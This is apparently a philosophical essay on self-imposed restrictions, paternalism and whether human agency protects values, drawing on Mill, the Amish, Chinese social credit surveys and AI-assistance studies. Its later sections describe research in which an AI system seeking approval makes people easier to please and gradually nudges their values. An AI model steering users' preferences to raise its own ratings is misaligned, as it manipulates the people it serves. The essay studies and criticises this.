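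The usual objection is that Mill has broken his own rule against interfering with people for their own good. If a competent adult wants to sell himself into slavery to pay for his daughter's operation, and the courts refuse to allow it for the sake of his future freedom, they seem to be overruling him for his own benefit. Gerald Dworkin concluded that Mill accepts a little paternalism where it preserves a person's wider ability to choose.

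Mill's defenders can reply that refusing to enforce a contract isn't interference. The father may serve his master for as long as he likes, and the police won't force him to return if he leaves. This is true, but nobody pays much for a slave who is free to leave, so the father still can't raise the money. A stronger reply is that a state has its own reasons not to help one person own another, whatever the slave wants. Mill's conclusion is then more secure, but no longer depends on his argument about liberty.

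The second step also applies, to a lesser degree, to any long contract, as Mill noticed. He discusses Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by declaring it over, and finds it too simple because a marriage creates expectations and often children. His argument therefore doesn't sharply distinguish five years in the army from a lifetime of slavery.

The fourth step is useful even without such a line. A soldier who is free to resign but stays gives new evidence each month that the army suits him well enough, whereas if he can't resign, the only evidence is what he wanted on the day he enlisted.

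### How Amish districts judge a device

Communities can also restrict their own choices. The Amish are Christian communities in North America who baptise people only when they are old enough to choose. They live in church districts of a few dozen families, and each district has an *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules about matters such as dress and technology.

Outsiders often suppose that the Amish reject whatever is modern. In practice, a district considers what a device would do to its families and its church, usually in something like the following way:

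1. Somebody starts using the device, often for work, and the ministers watch what happens.
2. If it seems to draw people away from home or make them less dependent on their neighbours, the ministers discuss it and may ask people to stop.
3. Twice a year, before communion, the ministers go through the rules and ask every baptised adult, women included, to agree to them.
4. If there is serious disagreement, the district may put off communion until its members have settled it.

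The resulting rules can look inconsistent to outsiders. Many districts forbid telephones in the house, where a call could interrupt dinner, but let several families share one in a shed at the end of a lane. A farmer can still ring the vet, but he has to walk to the shed first. Many districts also forbid members to own a car but let them hire a driver.

Because the Amish refuse technologies together, they also avoid the pressure that students feel to use social media because their peers do. A teenager without a phone misses very little if none of her friends has one. Each district also reconsiders what to allow every spring and autumn, so it can notice a gradual change that a single household might miss.

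### Children and the way out

Adults choose Amish life at baptism, usually in their late teens or early twenties. Someone who leaves before baptism can normally still visit home, but a baptised member who leaves may be shunned, which means relatives won't eat at the same table with them.

Amish children live under the rules before they have chosen them. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court considered the case of three fathers who had been fined $5 each for keeping their children out of school after the eighth grade, when Wisconsin required attendance until 16. The fathers argued that high school would teach competition and worldly success at the age when children were learning to be Amish. The Court ruled that the law violated the fathers' religious freedom. It also found no evidence that young people who left the Amish became a burden on society, and noted that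 they had practical skills and were used to work.

Justice William Douglas partly dissented because the Court had weighed the parents' wishes against the state's and had mostly ignored the children's. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and would have to break with the Amish to do it. Only one of the children had testified about her own religious views.

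The philosopher Chandran Kukathas would leave such communities alone. He thinks a group has authority over its members only because they go along with it, and that the only right outsiders must secure for them is the right to leave. There must also be a wider society willing to take in people who leave. He accepts that someone may lose a great deal by leaving, but he doesn't think that loss makes her unfree to go. He also doubts that a state strong enough to correct every community would use that power well.

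Susan Moller Okin replied that the right to leave a group is least useful to those who need it most. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger and grow up believing that obedience is their duty. A woman in this position may have no money and no idea how she would live elsewhere. She may also love her religion and her family and want only fairer treatment within them, so telling her that she can leave doesn't address her complaint. A group also has less reason to listen to members who can't leave, so a weak right of exit reduces her influence within it.

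Okin seems right that a legal right to leave isn't enough. By the usual estimates, more than four in five young Amish people choose baptism. That might mean the life suits them, or that only eight years of schooling have left them with few alternatives. As Mill's fourth step implies, their staying is good evidence that the life suits them only to the extent that they could have left. The evidence would be much stronger if a district taught its teenagers enough to get a job elsewhere and most of them still joined the church.

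### Approving of a score

As an example of a free people restricting itself, Fakepixels describes voters choosing a social credit system. China, which most readers will associate with such systems, has no universal national scoring scheme, according to Chen and Grossklags in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*. Many readers will imagine a national score that goes up and down with everything a citizen does, which Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, calls "more bogeyman than reality".

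"Social credit" refers to several different things. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a research brief from Stanford, lists blacklists for serious legal violations, a state-run financial credit register, commercial scores, and schemes run by city governments. Only 19 of about 330 cities had their own scheme.

One of these cities, which researchers call Meritown, starts every adult with 1,000 points and adds or subtracts points under 389 rules. Volunteering for 300 hours earns 50 points, which exactly offsets the penalty for abusing a family member. The police monitor people in the lowest grade. Petitioning the local government is legal but carries some of the most severe penalties.

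By 2023, cities had heavily altered or closed many of their social credit schemes, according to The Wire China's *The Grand Experiment* (2023). The planned national law had still not been enacted in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. But the project hasn't ended. The law firm CMS reports that the central government released a plan in April 2026 for a unified evaluation of companies. Fujian province has passed its own social credit rules. Xinhua's *《福建省社会信用条例》将于9月16日起施行* (2026) reports that 999,000 people in Xiamen, a city in the province, have signed up for a service tied to a personal score that lets them see a doctor without first paying a deposit.

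Surveys suggest that social credit is popular. *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (Kostka, 2019) found the strongest approval among older people and among wealthier, better-educated and urban people. Kostka's *What do people in China think about 'social credit' monitoring?* (Good Authority, 2019) reports that 80 per cent of 2,209 people approved and only 1 per cent disapproved. About three-quarters thought lack of trust was a problem in Chinese society, and they saw social credit as a way to strike back at swindlers and polluting firms.

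Few of these people can have had a scheme like Meritown's in mind. More than 80 per cent belonged to a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, a voluntary programme that offers perks such as cheap loans to people with good scores. Only 7 per cent knew they belonged to a local government scheme. Even where such a scheme was running, only 11 per cent of people knew they were in one, according to MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular*.

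Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested how learning more about social credit affects support for it. They randomly divided 750 students into four groups. One group learned that social credit could punish a drunk driver who had caused an accident, another learned that it could punish a citizen who had criticised the government, a third learned both, and the fourth learned neither.

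SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* reports that learning about the critic reduced support by 12 per cent, while learning about the drunk driver didn't increase it. Average support was 7.5 out of 10, so the drop was a little under one point. It was larger among students who got their information only from state media. That makes sense, since only 2.8 per cent of the state media reports the researchers examined were at all negative about social credit, and just one mentioned possible political repression, in a single sentence.

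### How free is that approval?

Ignorance explains only part of the support, because most of it remained after people heard the bad news. Much of this remaining support may be sincere. A woman who has lost her savings to a swindler, for example, has good reason to want swindlers on a list.

Some of the reported approval of social credit may reflect caution. Kostka found similar opinions in long interviews and took this as a sign of honest answers, but someone who is careful with a questionnaire will probably be careful with an interviewer too. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people a list of statements and asking only how many they agree with, so nobody has to admit to a particular opinion. People asked this way report far less support for the Communist Party than people asked directly. A similar study of social credit would be more informative than another direct survey.

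People may also support monitoring more when they expect it to apply to others. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* reports that Party members and others with close ties to the state are less likely to support these systems. Meritown's scheme monitors government employees most closely. Elster came to a similar view of politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he withdrew his earlier suggestion that a constitution is like Ulysses's ropes, because the people who write one are often trying to bind others.

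By the thin definition, nobody in Meritown chose its scheme freely, because the city enrolled every adult. Approving of the scheme in a survey isn't choosing it either, since the scheme continues whatever people answer. People also have little chance to hear of abuses or get them corrected, because China lacks free media and independent courts, as Daum notes in *Untrustworthy*. China is therefore not an example of a people freely restricting itself. But the surveys make it plausible that people would freely vote for such a scheme, particularly if they expected to be left alone while it caught cheats.

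These surveys also don't measure whether being scored changes what people value. To stay eligible for promotion, Meritown's public servants have to earn points by volunteering. Some may come to volunteer only for the points, as Nguyen would fear, while others may discover they enjoy it.

### Voting for a tyrant

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper discussed the most extreme case of collective consent, in which a majority votes to give all power to a tyrant. Someone who believes in majority rule then seems obliged both to accept the tyrant, because the majority chose him, and to oppose him, because the majority will no longer rule.

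Popper thought the paradox came from asking who should rule. People who answer "the majority" have no consistent reply when the majority chooses a tyrant. He thought the better question was how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage. On this view, the point of democracy is to let people remove a government without bloodshed. A democrat can then consistently oppose a vote to abolish elections, because she never claimed that the majority was always right. Popper admitted that no institution is foolproof and that a people may still destroy its democracy.

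His solution removes the contradiction but leaves a practical question, which is whether a constitution should forbid such votes in advance. Germany's does, by ruling out any amendment that would abolish democracy. (Germany in 1933 is a less clear example of voting away freedom than people often assume. The Nazis never won a majority in a free national election, and the parliament that gave Hitler his powers voted after the police had arrested or driven out the Communist members.)

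A ban like Germany's binds people who weren't alive to agree to it. Thomas Jefferson thought that the earth belongs to the living and suggested that every constitution should expire after 19 years. His objection is strong against a constitution that fixes the tax rate for ever, but weaker against one that only protects elections, because each generation can still change everything else, and a generation that abolished elections would bind its children far more tightly.

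### A lock that opens slowly

The table compares whom each restriction binds, how long it lasts, how people can get out of it and what they know at the start.

| Restriction | Whom it binds | How long | Way out | Knowledge at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses's ropes | Himself | Until the ship has passed | None | What the Sirens do |
| Locked savings | The saver | Until the goal | Documented emergencies | The rules, but not always one's own weakness |
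| The nobleman's document | His later self | For life | A wife who has promised to refuse | Little about the man he will become |
| A slave contract | The seller | For life | None | Little about the life ahead |
| Amish rules | Adult members and their children | For life, with a review twice a year | Fairly open before baptism, costly afterwards | A great deal about Amish life, less about any other |
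| Meritown's score | Every adult | No fixed end | None while living there | Often not even that the scheme exists |

A restriction can't protect people who can escape it on impulse, so an easy exit is sometimes a fault. The savings account would have been useless if clients could have emptied it just by asking, but a saver with a hospital bill could still get her money. The best exits are hard to use in a moment of temptation but available after some thought, or when circumstances have genuinely changed. A waiting period can achieve this, and so can letting someone the person trusts decide.

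The less people know when they accept a restriction, and the longer it lasts, the more they need a way to reverse it. Ulysses could do without one because he knew what the Sirens did and the ropes were for one voyage. Someone who sells himself into slavery has hardly any idea what he is agreeing to, and the agreement lasts until he dies. When a restriction also binds people who never agreed to it, such as children, the consent of those who did agree can't make up for the lack of a way to reverse it.

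Restrictions are most dangerous to values when they take away people's means of judging the restrictions. An Amish district that bans telephones can still discuss telephones every six months. In Meritown, residents lose points for petitioning the government, so complaining about the scoring rules, including the rule against petitioning, is risky. A ban on high school is somewhere in between, since it leaves young people free to question Amish life but gives them less to compare it with.

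The man with the meal service could safely try cooking every Sunday. He could promise his sister to do it for three months and pay her the price of a week's deliveries each time he missed a Sunday. After that he would be free to stop, and he would know much better whether he still cares about feeding people.

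## Is agency a precondition for keeping values, or a safeguard?

A man who tries cooking on Sundays to see whether he still cares about it is using his agency to check on a value. If somebody else decided how he spent his Sundays, he couldn't run the experiment. But he might still care about feeding people, while another man with complete control of his Sundays might not. When people claim that agency preserves values, they could mean any of four things:

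1. Agency is itself one of the things people value.
2. Without agency, people can't preserve any value.
3. With more agency, people are more likely to preserve their values.
4. With enough agency, people are certain to preserve them.

The second and third claims are easy to confuse. A driver needs air to survive a journey, but extra air won't help her in a crash. A seat belt will help her, although many drivers survive without one. Agency could be a precondition for keeping values, like the air, or a safeguard, like the seat belt. It could also be both or neither.

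### What the essay asserts

Fakepixels describes agency as a core human value, which is claim 1. Fakepixels also argues that agency makes it possible to protect other values, though a society may still let them fade, which asserts claim 2 and denies claim 4. To keep their values, Fakepixels adds, people also need a collective will to do so, supported by a culture that treats imperfection as authentic rather than inefficient.

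Tina He doesn't assert claim 3 at any of her levels, but her project depends on it. She wants to preserve human values by creating tools and stories that amplify agency, which makes sense only if more agency helps. Yet she also writes that people with greater agency are just as likely to embrace systems that diminish them. The two can be reconciled if, as her third level suggests, more agency helps where people have the will to keep their values and does harm where they don't.

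This comes close to saying that values survive if people go on valuing them. It still has some content, because people can value something and do nothing to maintain it, as the sister's friends did with their Saturday suppers. Those suppers needed several people willing to cook, but a clerk in a corrupt office can stay honest without any collective will, even if he would find it easier with company.

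### Values that outlast agency

People can keep their values after losing most of their freedom. In 1983 a Soviet court sent the poet Irina Ratushinskaya to a labour camp, where she could not choose her work, food or company. She still cared about poetry, and scratched poems into bars of soap with a matchstick, memorised them and washed them away. Prisoners also often value freedom itself more after losing it.

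A defender of claim 2 could reply that Ratushinskaya still had some agency, since she thought of a way to write, chose it and carried it out. This is true, but if that much agency is enough, the precondition is very easy to meet. She had lost nearly all her practical agency but kept control over her beliefs and values, so keeping a value can't require more than a bare minimum of practical agency.

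Tradition can also maintain a value without much choice. A woman in a fishing village might visit anyone who falls ill because everyone there does. She would be ashamed to miss a visit and would think badly of people who did, so this is a value and not just a habit. She could presumably question it, but she might keep it for 60 years without ever thinking to do so.

A third possibility is that other people look after the value. Suppose a lifelong vegetarian develops dementia and no longer remembers why he objected to meat. The staff of his care home keep cooking him vegetarian meals, although he would now happily eat meat. It seems more accurate to say that they are respecting a value he used to hold than that they have preserved it, because a value is a standard by which someone judges, and he no longer judges by this one.

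That reply works for an individual, but less well for a society. A few families might keep a craft alive for 50 years, until another generation takes it up again, while most people do nothing to save it. The families had agency, so a society may need *somebody* with agency to preserve its values. But a small committee of guardians could meet that condition while everyone else lived like the comfortable pets in Tina He's imagined future, which is not what she wants to preserve.

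Claim 2 is therefore false of most of what people call agency. But a person may need some capacity to judge for herself if a value is to be her own.

Claim 4 is easier to reject, since one counterexample is enough. Nguyen had ample agency when he let journal rankings displace the questions that had drawn him to philosophy, and he took years to return to them. His recovery suggests that agency can help, but it did not guarantee that he would keep his values. Someone could defend claim 4 by insisting that anyone who loses a value lacked real agency, but that would make the claim true by definition.

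### Four steps that can each fail

Agency is most plausibly a safeguard, as in claim 3. To see how it might work, suppose a woman who used to phone her mother every Sunday now sends a message instead.

1. She notices that she hasn't phoned for two months.
2. She judges the change, and decides that messages don't do what the calls did.
3. She refuses to go along with it next Sunday, when a message would be quicker.
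4. She reverses it by getting back into the habit of phoning.

She may miss the change because it was gradual or its cause was hard to see. Most people who wrote with the biased autocomplete didn't notice that their opinions had changed.

She may notice the change but misjudge it, because her standard has moved too and a message now seems enough. Ratings of conversations with Claude suggest that people can approve of exchanges that threaten their judgement. At the third step, she may know what she wants but send the message anyway because she is tired. A change can also be hard to reverse even for someone who is free to go back, as people who leave closed communities find; her mother, for example, may have got used to not talking.

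Some invented numbers show which steps matter most. Suppose each works four times out of five. Refusing and reversing can stand in for each other, since a woman who gives in this Sunday can still return to phoning later. So she keeps up the calls if she notices, judges well and manages at least one of the other two:

0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.61

If she noticed nine times out of ten, her chances would rise to 0.69. The same improvement in refusing would raise them only to 0.63. The steps aren't really independent, because exhaustion could impair all four. But the calculation suggests that giving people more options, which mainly helps with the last two steps, does little for someone who never reaches them.

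### Mill on choosing for oneself

Mill devotes a chapter of *On Liberty* to individuality, which is roughly the development of one's own character through one's own choices. He first argues that people can be wrong about how to live, just as they can be wrong about facts, so they should be free to correct their mistakes by trying different ways of living and seeing how they turn out. Customs deserve some respect as evidence of what earlier people learned, but those people may have had too little experience or drawn the wrong lesson from it, and even a sound lesson may not suit everybody.

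By itself, this might justify letting a few adventurous people experiment while everyone else copied the results. Mill's second argument gives the rest a reason to choose too: "The mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used." Someone who acts only from custom gets no practice in recognising or wanting what is best.

Mill accepts that a person could follow a guide along a good path and stay out of harm without ever choosing for himself, but thinks such a person would be worth less as a human being. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles and try legal cases, and thinks replacing people with them would be a considerable loss. Even if Mill is wrong about what makes people worth more, a person who has never practised judging will be badly placed to notice if his guide goes wrong.

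This is also the weakness of the village woman's value. Mill thinks even the best beliefs and practices tend to become mechanical when people forget the reasons for them, and then can't withstand the slightest shock. If somebody introduced a service that sent flowers to the sick, the woman might not be able to explain what a visit does that flowers don't, and her daughter might reasonably conclude that flowers are enough.

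Tina He wants a shared culture that supports human values, while Mill regards shared opinion as the main danger. Mill thinks people notice their own faults largely by meeting people unlike themselves. If everyone becomes alike, he argues, they soon lose the ability to imagine living differently, so they have to resist conformity early.

Part of Mill's evidence is false. He presents China as having stood still for thousands of years, which was a common European prejudice. His argument also supports improving values more than preserving them. A woman who examines ten inherited values may keep seven, and Mill would count that as a success even if her grandparents didn't.

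So agency is a better safeguard against erosion than against change. But this reasoning may be circular. If being able to revise a change is part of what makes it an ordinary change of mind rather than erosion, then agency protects people from erosion partly by definition. A fairer test would be whether people with more agency keep more of the values they would still defend after hearing how their lives had changed. The experiments on phones, writing tools and companions didn't test this.

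### Skills that need practice

The second step, judging a change, takes skill. Brian Patrick Green, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing the ability to make moral decisions through lack of practice. He expects people to lose this ability as they delegate decisions to AI systems, unless they make an effort to keep it. Green takes the idea from the philosopher Shannon Vallor's 2015 paper, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, whose title also allows for technologies that build moral skill.

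A woman who asks an AI assistant about every quarrel with her brother could still value fairness but become worse at seeing what it requires. She might not notice that he is frightened about their mother, or that his apology is sincere.

Most of the evidence that assistance can weaken unaided performance concerns ordinary skills. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an assistant that would supply the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

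The first experiment may have exaggerated the difference. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with an assistant could pass that test by asking for the answers. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before the assistance began. The gap in correct answers shrank to about six percentage points (71 against 77 per cent), and the difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance.

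People's results seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of people with an assistant said they mostly used it to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, whereas those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent. But people chose how to use it, and their pay didn't depend on getting the problems right, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the task.

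Each session lasted about 10 to 15 minutes, and the final test came immediately after the assisted problems. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. The results also concern fractions and reading comprehension, not moral judgement, and a person can lose a skill without losing the value it serves, as a retired pianist with arthritis may love music as much as ever.

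The skipped problems are slightly more relevant to values, because skipping reflects willingness to try as well as ability. Someone who gives up sooner will find it harder to reverse a change. If the man with the meal service ruins his first two Sunday dinners, he may decide he doesn't care about cooking, when he is only out of practice.

### Whether people can feel their agency going

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that nothing in human psychology reliably warns people when they are losing control. The first step would be fairly secure if people could always feel that loss. The paper is conceptual and concerns AI systems far more capable than people, including systems that do exactly what people intend.

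They first distinguish feeling in control from being in control. On one well-known theory, the brain predicts what a movement will do and compares the prediction with what happens. If a woman reaches for a cup and her hand arrives where she expected, the movement feels like hers. The comparison helps her distinguish moving her arm from having someone else move it, but it doesn't show why she wanted the cup or whether an advertisement gave her the idea.

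The feeling of agency can also be mistaken. Mitelut and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers made people feel they had caused events they hadn't, and others in which people preferred an option that gave them more control to one with a better result. An assistant could exploit that preference by offering people many small choices while they lost the important ones.

Mitelut and colleagues also do not expect basic psychological needs to protect people. According to self-determination theory, people need to feel that they choose in line with their own values, that they belong, and that they are good at something. Mitelut and colleagues argue that even enslaved people could meet these needs by choosing among the few options left to them, growing close to one another, and becoming skilled at forced work.

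This example supports their argument less than they intend. Enslaved people have often rebelled or fled at terrible risk, which suggests that a few permitted choices didn't satisfy them. The argument is more convincing for a comfortable loss of control, in which nobody suffers enough to object. Even then, it shows only that the warning can fail. The experiments on the feeling of control mostly concern actions lasting a few seconds. Someone who can't feel her options narrowing may also learn that they are from her diary or a friend.

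### Counting future options separately

Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to protect agency directly, instead of relying on people to object when they lose it. A system that chooses only the actions it expects a person to rate most highly could earn better ratings by making her easier to please. She also won't rate the system lower for the loss of an option if she doesn't notice that loss.

One might reply that agency is something people value, so a system that understood their values would protect it anyway. Mitelut and colleagues think this is unsafe, because the system can change those values and may trade agency away for other benefits. They would score each action by adding two terms:

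expected approval + future freedom

Future freedom is the total worth of the goals the person will still be able to pursue. In a plain total, a large gain in one goal could hide the loss of another. When a goal's worth has declined, the measure therefore multiplies what remains by a factor chosen to penalise the loss.

Suppose a woman about to retire could sing, cook or travel, and each is worth 5 to her, for a total of 15. An assistant's plan would raise singing to 12, reduce cooking to 1 and leave travel at 5, for a total of 18. But if the value of a declining goal is multiplied by −3, cooking counts as −3 and the total falls to 14, so the plan looks worse than doing nothing.

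But the formula oddly gives the assistant a higher score for destroying an option than for damaging it. If the plan eliminated cooking, cooking's remaining worth would be 0, and −3 times 0 is 0, so the total would be 17. Basing the penalty on the amount lost, rather than on what remains, would fix this.

A harder problem is who decides which goals promote well-being, since Mitelut and colleagues count only those. As a starting point, they suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which covers slavery and arbitrary arrest but not whether people keep up everyday practices such as cooking. They also argue that AI systems should increasingly take over from people in judging effects on human agency. That may be necessary if the effects become too complicated for people to follow, but people would then be protecting their agency by delegating one of its most important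 uses.

### How a weak nudge can win

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the danger by simulating a person who repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally rewarding in the long run. Outside influences make the value of each option drift up and down at random, and over 10,000 steps the person keeps choosing all four about equally often.

The researchers then added an AI system that recommends whichever option it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation also raises the value of that option, by 1/200 as much as the random influences. By the end, one option dominates and the other three have almost disappeared.

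Rough arithmetic shows how such a weak nudge could matter. Suppose each random step moves a value up or down by 1. Most steps cancel out, so after 10,000 steps the value has typically drifted by about √10,000, or 100. A nudge of 0.005 per step, always in the same direction, adds up to 10,000 × 0.005, or 50. So although the nudge is 200 times smaller than a random step, its total effect is half the typical random drift.

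The nudge also reinforces itself. An option that happens to move ahead gets recommended, which pushes it further ahead and makes it more likely to be recommended again. Random drift, by contrast, is as likely to shrink the lead as to extend it.

Giving the system a fixed picture of the person's original values reduced the effect but didn't remove it, presumably because a system that never updates can still push in one direction. A strict limit on how far the system could move any value kept all four options in use. Mitelut and colleagues call that result trivial because the limit directly prevents what they were trying to avoid.

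The simulation assumes, rather than shows, that each recommendation makes a person value the recommended thing more, and that she never gets bored or suspicious. Real people do tire of things, as the participants who talked to the warmer AI companions did within a month. The simulated person also has only one adviser and no friends with other tastes.

Settling on one option isn't necessarily a loss either. The simulated person received more total reward with the AI system than without it, though that reward was measured by values the system had helped to change. A man who tries four equally enjoyable hobbies and ends up playing only chess may have lost nothing he cares about. In the model, the other options stay available, but the person stops wanting them. Whether that counts as erosion depends on what the options were and whether the person could come to want them again. Mitelut and colleagues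 call this type of result catastrophic for humanity's future, but a model with four interchangeable options can't establish that.

Such an influence would be hard to notice while its effect was still small, because after 100 steps the nudge has added up to only 0.5, while random drift has typically moved the value by about 10. A person watching herself from week to week would see mostly noise, and might have to compare years to see that the changes kept going in the same direction.

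## When may others step in?

A woman may not notice that her values are drifting, but her friends might. Hardly anyone would object if they told her what they had seen, but people disagree about whether her friends, a company or a government may do more.

Imagine a librarian in her thirties who moved to a new city and began talking to an AI companion. Three years later she talks to it every night and no longer sees her friends. She knows it is a program. She is cheerful, does her job well and finds people more tiring than the companion, although she used to say that her friends were the best thing in her life. Her oldest friend wants someone to intervene.

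### Mill's rule

Mill holds in *On Liberty* that society may force or pressure an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." One of his reasons is that an adult usually knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do, and cares more about how her life goes. Mill also expects the public to interfere badly, because people tend to mistake their own tastes for other people's good.

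By this rule, nobody may take away the librarian's companion app. Her friends miss her, but she doesn't owe them her evenings. They may still argue with her, plead with her or give up on her. If she were neglecting a small child for the app, Mill would let the state step in for the child's sake.

Mill exempts children from the rule and allows one brief kind of interference with adults. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that an officer knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the officer may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and the man knows it, the officer should let him cross.

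Mill was less sure about people who profit from other people's weaknesses. He thought the law had to tolerate gambling, but he saw arguments on both sides about gambling houses, whose owners make money by encouraging people to play, and he declined to settle the matter. Most current proposals about addictive apps raise the same question, since they restrict companies rather than users.

### Choices, means and later consent

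Joel Feinberg gave soft paternalism its standard form in *Harm to Self* (1986). On this view, others may stop someone from harming herself only if she isn't acting voluntarily enough, or for as long as they need to find out whether she is. How voluntary is "enough" depends on the stakes, so Feinberg would require a dangerous and permanent choice to be more voluntary than a choice about how to spend an evening.

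A soft paternalist would ask why the librarian stays with the companion. She may be depressed, or the app may make her feel guilty whenever she says goodnight, as some companion apps do. Either would justify helping her or stopping the app's tactics. If she understands her situation and still prefers the companion, the soft paternalist has to leave her alone. A hard paternalist could limit her hours with it anyway, on the ground that friends would be better for her.

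Paternalists also differ in whether they correct a person's means or her ends. If the librarian uses the app to feel less lonely and it is making her lonelier, limiting it corrects her means. If she wants undemanding conversation, which the app gives her, limiting it because she *ought* to want friendship would correct her ends. Hard paternalists needn't correct anyone's ends. For example, a seat-belt law overrides a driver who has knowingly chosen not to wear a belt, but it serves her own aim of staying alive.

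In his 1972 paper *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin tries to justify interference by appealing to consent. A parent who makes a child learn to read relies on the child coming to welcome it later. For adults, Dworkin asks which limits on their freedom fully rational people would accept in advance, as a sort of insurance against their own foreseeable lapses. He puts the burden of proof on the authorities and requires them to use the least restrictive method that works.

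Later consent is a poor guide in the librarian's case. If the state blocked her companion app for a year, she might make friends and be grateful. But if she kept using it for that year, she would probably be grateful that nobody had interfered. Her gratitude would be a better guide if she had recently lived both ways and could go back to the app whenever she liked.

The insurance idea fits her case better. Three years ago she might well have agreed that, if she ever stopped seeing people, her friend could insist on a month's break. But she never agreed to this, and her friend can only guess what terms she would have wanted.

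### Nudging people towards their own goals

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein proposed a gentler way to help people, the nudge, which changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or making one much more expensive. They wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves", by helping them reach their own goals.

Advocates of nudging favour defaults most. An employer can enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or require them to choose. More people save when enrolment is automatic, though all three arrangements leave the same options open. A companion app could similarly close at eleven by default and let the user reopen it.

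*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) sets out Sunstein's defence of this approach and several objections to it. Sunstein argues that nobody can avoid nudging, because every choice has to be presented in some way. If the app doesn't close at eleven, it stays open by default. He would rule out nudges that serve illicit ends, such as keeping a government in power, and thinks officials owe citizens transparency.

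Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, replies that an influence can be unavoidable without being planned. Many old cities grew without a planner, and calling their crooked streets "urban planning" wouldn't show that planning is inevitable. He also thinks a liberal government must distinguish between acting and leaving things alone, because there are many things it has no right to prevent. This means officials must defend each default on its merits, not that any particular default is wrong.

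Nudges may also achieve less than their supporters hope. Koralus cites one analysis that found no remaining evidence for them after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. (That analysis pooled very different kinds of nudge, so some may still work.)

Sarah Conly thinks nudging doesn't go far enough. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people reason so badly about some things that respecting their choices doesn't help them. A smoker who wants a long life is acting against her own goal, and a warning label still lets her smoke, so Conly would ban cigarettes. She sets four conditions for this kind of coercion: the activity must conflict with people's own long-term goals, the measure must work, its benefits must exceed its costs, and no more efficient measure can be available.

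Conly would use force, but only to correct the means people choose to reach their ends. Her argument is therefore strong in the smoker's case but weak in the librarian's. If friendship is no longer one of the librarian's long-term ends, the companion doesn't conflict with those ends, so Conly's first condition isn't met.

### Can planners know what people want?

Thaler and Sunstein, like Conly, assume that people who make mistakes still have underlying goals of their own. The economist Robert Sugden doubts this. With Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he imagines a customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. A planner can't settle which is better for the customer by asking what he would take if he reasoned perfectly, because reasoning alone doesn't determine whether cake is worth the calories. The customer may have no settled preference to discover.

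In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden concludes that economists should try to widen people's opportunities instead of guessing at their true preferences. This works quite well for the choice between cake and fruit, but less well for the smoker, who has said plainly for years that she wants to quit.

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), add that even a planner with the right goal would need a great deal of local knowledge. Invented figures for the eleven o'clock default show why. Suppose 20 of every 100 users stay up too late and would each gain 5 from the default, while the other 80 would each lose 1 because it annoys them. The net gain is 100 − 80 = 20. If half of the late users already set their own alarm, the default helps only ten people, and there is a net loss of 30 (50 − 80).

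The planner also has to reach the people who have self-control problems. Koralus cites research finding that warning labels on sugary drinks barely affected these people. People without such problems reacted more strongly and disliked the labels. The phone study also found that self-control problems varied widely between people.

One could try to correct people's preferences for bias before satisfying them. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that every such correction depends on a judgement from outside those preferences. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information, or which conditions, such as addiction, disqualify a choice. They don't think this makes correction impossible, but anyone who corrects preferences can no longer claim to be merely reading them.

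These objections are strongest against fine adjustments to ordinary tastes. A planner doesn't need precise figures to know that most people would rather not have an app trick them into staying on it.

### When the standards themselves have changed

"As judged by themselves" is clearest when a person's standards don't change. The smoker, for example, wanted to quit last year and still wants to. But the librarian's standards have changed, so the phrase could refer to at least three different judges.

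Her earlier self, three years ago, would have asked her friend to get her away from the companion. Her present self wants everyone to leave her alone. Her idealised self is the person she would be if she knew everything relevant and had time to think, but the answer depends on whom one idealises. Give the facts to the present librarian, and she may say that she knows all this and still prefers her evenings as they are. Give them to the woman of three years ago, and she may be horrified. (Or she may find the companion more appealing than she expected.)

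A planner can therefore honestly claim to serve the librarian's own standards while doing either of two opposite things. When her selves disagree, outsiders have a better claim to restore her ability to judge than to decide which self is right. Her friend could describe the three years to her in full, keep inviting her and perhaps persuade her to spend a few Thursdays with people. The app's makers could make it easy to leave. Either self could use this help without accepting the other's judgment.

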